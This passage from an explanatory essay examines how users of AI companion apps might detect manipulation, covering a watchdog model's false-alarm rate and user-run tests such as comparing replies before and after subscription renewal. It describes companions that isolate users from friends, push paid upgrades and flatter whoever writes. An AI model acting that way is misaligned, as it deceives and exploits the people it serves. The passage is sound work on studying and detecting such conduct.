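False alarms would matter more over time. In the plain-warning group, the watchdog model flagged about 87% of the manipulative replies and about 23% of the others. That may be tolerable when more than a third of the replies are manipulative, as they were in the experiment. If a companion tried to manipulate its user in only one reply out of 100, the same model would flag about 23 of those 100 replies and be right about at most one. Because nearly all the warnings would be false, the user would soon learn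 to ignore them.

Long acquaintance could also make a warning more useful. If the woman read that an app discourages its users from seeing friends, she could search ten months of messages for mentions of her sister, whereas a new user would have to take the warning on trust. In the week-long texting experiment, many people saw the signs clearly after researchers told them that one partner was an AI. A warning that gives her something specific to look for might have a similar effect, though it could also lead her to find a pattern that isn't there.

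At modest cost, researchers could test how attachment changes a warning's effect by adding the warning to an existing trial that lasts several weeks. They would show it to some participants in the first session and to others in the twentieth, then compare how much each group's trust and choices changed. A four-week trial is much shorter than ten months, but it would show whether the warning's effect starts to fade as people grow attached.

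### What users can try themselves

The suggestions in this part come from theory and from users' own habits, and nobody has tested whether they help people judge a companion's motives.

The woman could test the companion by asking for advice where an honest answer would cost the provider money, such as whether the free version would be enough for her or how to move her chats to a rival. A company can prepare its model for such questions, so a bad answer would be stronger evidence than a good one. Suppose a caring companion would recommend the free version 90% of the time when it met her needs, and an exploitative one 70% of the time. If she initially thought it 50% likely that the companion cares, an honest recommendation would raise that only to 56%, while a sales pitch would lower it to 25%.

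She could also mention regular plans to see her sister on evenings when she usually chats, and record the replies for several weeks. Writing down beforehand what a good friend would say might keep her from reading the replies too charitably.

Two users of the same app could run a small experiment by sending it the same message on the same evening, one just before her subscription renews and the other just after, and comparing the replies. They would have to do this many times, or with many other users, because a language model's replies vary by chance. If the replies before renewal kept differing from those after, the difference would be hard to explain by anything the users had said.

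Some people already run informal tests of this sort for flattery. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) examined discussions in a large Reddit community about ChatGPT. Users described proposing deliberately bad ideas to see whether the chatbot would object, pretending to be someone else, and asking a rival chatbot the same question. The woman could describe a quarrel with her sister as if she were the sister. If the companion supported whichever sister seemed to be writing, she could not use its support to judge who was right.

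These tests can reveal a habit of agreeing but provide less evidence about motive. A second chatbot is also a weaker check than it seems, because its developer may have trained it on the same kind of approval. A friend who uses neither chatbot would be a more independent judge, but the woman would have to let the friend read the messages.
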